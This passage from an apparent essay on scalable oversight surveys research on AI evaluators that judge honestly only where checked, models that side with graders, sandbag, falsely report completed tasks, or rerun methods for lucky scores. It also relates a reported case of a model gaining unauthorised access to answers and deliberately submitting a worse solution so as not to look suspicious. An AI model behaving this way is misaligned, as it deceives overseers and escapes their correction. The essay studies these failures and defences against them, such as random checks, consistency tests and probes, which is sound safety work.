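Researchers could count all these failures because they had correct answers, or at least other judges to compare with. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with work on which people are confidently and consistently wrong. If the anchor set contained such work, A would seem more accurate the more closely it copied people's mistakes.

The work lacks precise criteria, but people can judge some things reliably without them. They can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for example, though it would be hard to write down exactly what makes something a bus. Scientific judgement is less dependable. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Scientists often correct such mistakes because later results expose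 them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

Safety tests are hard to interpret because researchers can't test a powerful system where it could do serious harm. They use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and have to judge how much they can infer from these about real use.

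Combining evidence is also difficult when the uncertainties are related. Suppose each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing some danger. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. But if every study relies on the same theory, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and none can detect the danger when the theory is wrong, the chance is at least 10%. Treating the studies as independent would then make the overall conclusion far too confident, even if each study were sound given its assumptions.

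AI could make the errors harder to find, because its mistakes may not look like human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what it is being tested for. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review, and their arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow. Agents built from the same model are likely to share errors. Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

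Training on easier tasks might avoid the need for human verdicts on the hard ones. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns enough about model behaviour to design a better one. But if the existing tests mainly measure whether a model detects that it is being tested, the agent will learn to predict that instead. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that such training is only as good as the tests it uses. They are also not convinced that transfer explains why models trained mostly on checkable tasks have become good at writing. People can judge writing fairly well, so models may have learned it directly from human feedback.

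They see two ways to find out whether an easier task is a good substitute. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict the results, or find better ways to judge the hard task. To test either approach, they suggest using work that only experts can judge, or research completed after a model's training cutoff.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already made a more optimistic case in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He argues that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, in which people run experiments, interpret the results, and test what their interpretations predict. People have a good record of judging such work in fields like physics and biology. Companies that want AI to do research in those fields also have a strong financial incentive to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

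Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, such as work on overall safety strategies, where people can only think about the arguments and debate them. He wants to automate experimental work first and use it to improve methods for evaluating conceptual research.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many experimental results into one judgement, which is one of the tasks Bowkis and colleagues think people do badly. They disagree mainly about how much can be checked before that stage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an automated search for bad behaviour involves choices about what to look for and how to interpret it. Carlsmith argues convincingly that people can tell whether an experiment was done well. But it is much harder to tell whether its result will hold for a more capable system,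 and an experiment on current models can't settle that.

### Alignment failures that people can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) covers ten failures for which public tests already exist, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue that automation is safer here than on the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because a test determines whether a method works.

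Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, they could see their scores on three to five tests but not on a hidden one. The best method improved the hidden score for all ten failures, and the gains held up on larger models. When agents had only one test, their methods didn't generalize, which supports Anthropic's earlier advice to use several.

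The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had considered. But the agents had an advantage, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

However, the best method for each failure also made the model worse at following instructions, and for five of the failures the instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers had a check to reject methods that damaged a model's abilities, but these methods passed because the check's instruction-following test had only 200 prompts and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

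In another experiment, which resembles a link in a chain, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same score, so the 65% doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to a different test.

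In the main experiments, the agents didn't optimise for the audit, and their methods still improved behaviour for almost every failure. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged those audits, so it may share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the training. Another Claude model, Opus 4.8, did the final check for cheating and confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of these, agents ran the same method again in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 was the method the researchers reported.

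Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to the open-ended research that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Some failures may be too new, or too rare in current models, for anyone to have written a test for them, so the agents would have no score to improve.

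## Evaluators that may act differently where nobody can check

An evaluator can also judge hard items badly on purpose. If model A can tell which proofs the mathematician is able to check, it could mark those accurately and give whatever verdicts suit its own aims on the rest. We call such an evaluator strategic. An anchor set can't establish transfer even for an honest evaluator, but an honest evaluator usually has no particular reason to start failing just beyond the hardest proof the mathematician can check. A strategic evaluator has a reason to fail there because nobody can catch its false verdicts.

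Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that A is strategic, and that an honest A would mark all 300 short proofs correctly. A strategic A would try to do the same. If it always succeeds, a perfect score should leave her estimate at 10%, whether A marks 300 proofs or 3,000.

The anchor set helps only if a strategic evaluator sometimes misjudges what she can check. If A were strategic and revealed itself on 1% of short proofs, it would have a 5% chance of passing all 300, and a perfect score would lower her estimate that A is strategic from 10% to about 0.5%. If it revealed itself on one proof in 10,000, it would pass 97% of the time, and she would learn almost nothing from a perfect score. The test therefore gets weaker as evaluators get more capable, and is weakest at the far end of the chain, where the most capable ones are.

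A chain also makes it easy for an evaluator to tell which items people can check, because the anchor items are easier by design. In this example, A can tell from the length of the proof alone.

### Leike's objection

Leike calls it a "leap of faith" to rely on a model's generalization for tasks that people can't evaluate and have no ground truth for. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* he grants that developers might have plenty of evidence from other settings and be able to check a few cases at great expense. But he expects superhuman models to understand when developers are taking the leap, which makes it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us".

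A given model won't necessarily act differently where nobody can check. The argument applies only to a model whose goals differ from its developers' and that can recognise when they have stopped checking. But good results on the anchor set wouldn't reveal such a model.

Leike says he is not a fan of the leap, and suggests ways to use generalization without depending on it. For instance, developers could train their best model using human judgement assisted by AI, then evaluate it with a separate reward model that generalizes from human labels, and investigate if the two disagree. In our chain, this would mean treating model E's verdict on a long proof as one piece of evidence instead of as conclusive.

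### Students that deviate where the teacher is unsure

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested whether strong models taught by weaker ones behave well where the weak model has knowledge and badly where it has none. The weak models taught the strong ones to recognise which of two responses was harmless. The strong models also had a second objective that could conflict with harmlessness, such as being helpful. The models ranged from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

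The conflict made the students get some items wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues wanted to know where those new errors fell. They treated a model as knowing an item if it gave the right answer with high confidence, usually at least 75%, after training on correct labels. The most worrying errors are on items that the student knows and the teacher doesn't, since the student could have avoided them and the teacher can't see them. This gives

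deception score = new errors on items only the student knows / all new errors

Errors of this kind appeared in almost every experiment, and the score rose as the gap in ability widened. Putting an intermediate model between teacher and student reduced the problem somewhat, which mildly supports using a chain with small steps.

"Deception" overstates what the score measures. A stronger student knows more items that its teacher doesn't, so the score would rise even if the errors fell at random. If such items rose from 10% to 40% of the total, random errors would raise the score from about 10% to about 40%. A high score is evidence of selective errors only if it exceeds the share of such items.

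The training labels also suggest an explanation that involves no plan to deceive. The teacher supplied probabilities, not just verdicts. Where it was 95% sure, its label pushed the student strongly towards one answer, but where it was 55% sure, the push was weak and the other objective could determine the answer. A student could therefore follow its teacher where the teacher was confident and deviate elsewhere. The mathematician would still have much the same problem, because A's errors would be concentrated where she can't see them.

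### Models that side with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied what they call reward-seeking, where a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that shares the developers' aims, so nobody can tell the two apart by their graded behaviour.

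To separate the two, the researchers gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and compared their behaviour. They tested snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

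| Snapshot | Told the grader rewards honesty | Told the grader rewards finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

Someone who looked only at the middle column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. An anchor set has the same limitation if the evaluator believes that accurate verdicts earn approval there.

The documents used to instil these beliefs also made honesty more prominent, which probably lowered the early snapshot's rates in both columns. The difference between the columns is more informative than either figure alone, and it grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots also sided more with the grader over users or developers on average, though the strength of the trend varied. Behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between parties other than the grader. These results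 show that training for ability can produce the behaviour as a side effect, though they don't measure the o3 that OpenAI released.

A reward-seeker may seek only the grader's approval, with no hidden goal, and its behaviour is then hard to predict when there is no grader. If the grader makes mistakes, the model will aim for what looks correct. Højmark and colleagues also consider models that seek approval to protect some other aim, but their measurement doesn't distinguish the two kinds of model. They cite an incident from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

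### Training a model that is holding back

If a model is already sandbagging, a weaker supervisor may still train it to stop. Ryd and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, in a study covered by The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. The model gave plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems. The supervisors were GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also had ten answers they knew were right.

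The table gives the share of the model's full performance that each kind of training recovered.

| Training | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Reinforcement learning with a weak supervisor | Almost always failed |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning on ten verified answers | Failed |

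Imitation worked much worse with the weaker supervisor, recovering only 40% on mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone usually taught the model to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor, so its reward rose without any gain in accuracy. With the ten verified answers, the model couldn't fool the supervisor, but it never tried enough correct answers for training to reward them. Starting with imitation got the model to attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then build on. The combination worked even with Llama 3.1 8B.

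The result for ten answers is encouraging for training with small anchor sets. The ten answers must have drawn out an ability the model already had. If a few verified long proofs could do the same for A, they would be worth a lot of expert time.

But the mathematician couldn't learn from those ten answers how accurate A had become, and testing A on ten more would give her only a rough idea. The researchers could report that training had recovered 83% or 99% of the model's performance because they had answers to the test questions. The ten answers also presumably came from the same kinds of problem as the test, in which case the experiment didn't test generalization from easy problems to hard ones.

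The method also depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the model could tell them apart, recovery with the weaker supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, imitation reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then partly brought it back because the model learned to answer correctly in training while still sandbagging outside it.

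The Decoder concludes that training and deployment have to look the same to the model. Developers can use the same prompts and settings in both, but the mathematician can't make a two-page proof look like an 80-page one, so she would need to include some long proofs in the training set. The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem, since the sandbagging was artificial and might have been shallower than a habit a model developed on its own. But the researchers who prepared the sandbagging model knew how the others would try to train it, which should have made the test harder.

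### Checking hard items at random

The most direct way to deal with a strategic evaluator is to check some of the hard items anyway. Leike mentions using extremely expensive evaluations in rare cases. For a long proof, that might mean having several specialists check it for weeks, or translating all of it into Lean. If the mathematician randomly chooses which proofs to check after A has given its verdicts, A can't single out those proofs to judge honestly.

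Random checks also avoid the transfer assumption, because they measure A's accuracy on the long proofs themselves. If A is wrong on 1% of these proofs, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one false verdict. The chance falls to 26% if A is wrong on 0.1%, and to 3% if A gives a deliberately false verdict on only one proof out of 10,000. At one week of expert time per proof, 300 checks would take one person almost six years.

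So random checks usually catch frequent errors but are likely to miss a rare lie, which may matter most. The mathematician could check the most important proofs more often, but A might be able to guess which those are. She would do better to check every proof that a major decision depends on, if there are few enough.

The experts also have to be able to settle the proofs she draws. If they can't settle 60 of the 300, A could have been wrong on as many as 20% of the sample, even if it was right about the other 240. Replacing the 60 with easier proofs would hide the problem, because a strategic evaluator could behave well on any long proof that looks as though an expert could settle it.

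A model that cares about approval may behave well because a check is possible. This works only while the check can still affect something the model cares about. If A's verdict leads immediately to a decision that nobody can reverse, finding out a month later that A lied is not much use.

### Waiting for the answer

Some items become checkable later. A forecast can be compared with what happened, and mathematicians may find the flaw in a proof after it has been public for a year. OpenAI's change of mind about one of its First Proof submissions was a small example. The mathematician could record A's verdicts now and score them once the answers are known.

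Delayed answers give her ground truth that neither she nor A had when A gave its verdicts. Collecting them can also take her little work, because somebody else often finds them. But they show how A judged a year ago, and developers may have replaced that version since. The answers that arrive also aren't a random sample, because people announce flaws in proofs more readily than they announce that a proof is still fine, and they may never look closely at an obscure proof.

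A strategic evaluator could also predict which questions will later be answered. It might be careful when judging the likely result of next month's experiment but careless with a safety judgement that nobody will test. Delayed answers therefore help most when the evaluator can't easily predict which questions will get them.

### Comparing the evaluator's answers with one another

The mathematician can also look for contradictions without knowing the correct verdict. Leike proposes many checks of this kind. One is to ask a model the same question in different ways, preferably without letting it share information between the attempts. Another is to compare its verdict on a whole task with its verdicts on the parts.

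The second check would expose A*, the evaluator that reverses A's verdict on every proof longer than five pages. If a sound 80-page proof were split into short pieces, A* would accept nearly all of them but reject the whole proof. A strategic evaluator that recognised the pieces could reject one of them to make its verdicts consistent. An honest evaluator could also look inconsistent, because a proof that misuses a lemma may be wrong even if every page is fine on its own. A contradiction is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the evaluator is dishonest.

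Leike argues that a model which passes enough of these checks must be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". A liar needs more ability to pass each additional check, and he hopes that passing them all would take more ability than the best models have. Suppose a liar has a 90% chance of passing any one check. If the checks were independent, it would pass all 20 of a set of 20 about 12% of the time. But if the same skill lets it pass every check, its chance could be close to 90%. Since E is more capable than A, the ability required to pass would also have to rise along the chain.

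Repeating a question helps less against a strategic evaluator than against ordinary mistakes, because averaging the answers removes random variation and a deliberate lie would not be random. The AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau compared two ways of using extra critiques when an AI judge scores a solution. Averaging the scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but searching for the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems when the critics also faced rebuttals.

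Adding other evaluators helps more if they are independent. Pfau argues that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that one model, or a few closely related models, can't correct errors this way. Copies of a strategic evaluator could give the same false verdict without communicating, since each would have the same reasons for choosing it.

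### Looking inside the model

An evaluator might give a false verdict while some part of its internal activity still represents the true one. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions, and these probes recovered much of this information on hard questions where the model's own answers were unreliable. A similar probe could flag long proofs that A accepts even though A's internal activity suggests they are wrong.

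The advantage of a probe is that it doesn't depend on A answering honestly. But somebody has to train it on items with known verdicts, then assume that the same pattern of activity means the same thing on harder items. This is the same transfer assumption as before, applied to the probe instead of to A. The probe could instead detect what A expects the mathematician to believe, which matches the truth on the short proofs she grades correctly but may not on harder ones.

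Reading A's written reasoning is easier but less dependable. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that researchers can recover some of this reasoning only from the model's internal activity. Their method suggests another test. A researcher could give two copies of A opposite beliefs about whether people will check its verdicts, then compare their verdicts on the same long proofs. If the verdicts differed, the researcher would know that A's judgement depended on whether it expected to be checked, even without knowing which verdicts were right. But the changed belief has to be convincing. Some models that recognised a test of this kind sided with users because they thought the graders wanted this.

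### Yudkowsky and Irving

Researchers disagree about whether such checks can ever be enough. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate on scalable oversight between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. Yudkowsky began by saying he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems much more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

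Yudkowsky has long argued that methods that work on weak, safe systems are likely to fail on strong, dangerous ones. For example, a method that learns from a system's bad behaviour is safe only while that behaviour can't do much harm. In our chain, people could correct a mistake about A but might be unable to detect or undo one about E. Success at the early links would then be weak evidence about the last one.

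Irving shares much of this distrust. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he expects a shift as AI passes human ability, and that none of today's data comes from after that shift. He recalled an earlier Google DeepMind project, Sparrow, in which a model had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it wrote racist poems.

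He also thinks a weak judge can make a model worse. A Go program that trains only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. An evaluator trained to get a weaker evaluator's approval could learn similar tricks.

Asking a strong model to explain itself may not solve this either. In experiments at OpenAI, people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, even if the honest debater suspected there was one. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and that the problem could affect any form of scalable oversight. It would be serious for the mathematician, who fears a long, plausible proof with a flaw that no available evaluator can find.

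The two therefore seem to disagree more about whether people can make the leap safe than about whether it is safe today. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies' current mix of training, oversight and monitoring could work, although he knows of no strong argument that it will. He hopes a model that is close enough to good behaviour would help train better-behaved successors. To find out when that happens, he wants small experiments that reproduce the obstacles expected from superhuman systems, and mathematical models in which researchers can prove that a method works or fails. He says nobody can currently prove that scalable oversight would work, even in a simplified setting.

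That seems a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't give the mathematician a reason to trust E yet. Pfau adds that models can learn how a formal argument relates to a clear account of it from the many explanations of proofs that people have written. Once models work beyond human ability, they will have less of this writing to learn from, and their training will depend more on people's preferences, which are a less reliable guide.

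Yudkowsky doubted institutions as well as methods, and Irving partly agrees with him about institutions. Irving thinks the methods that work may be more expensive and perhaps two to ten times slower than the ones that don't, which would make them hard for competing companies to adopt. He would like AI development to slow down now, and thinks even a little pressure from governments to coordinate could be enough.
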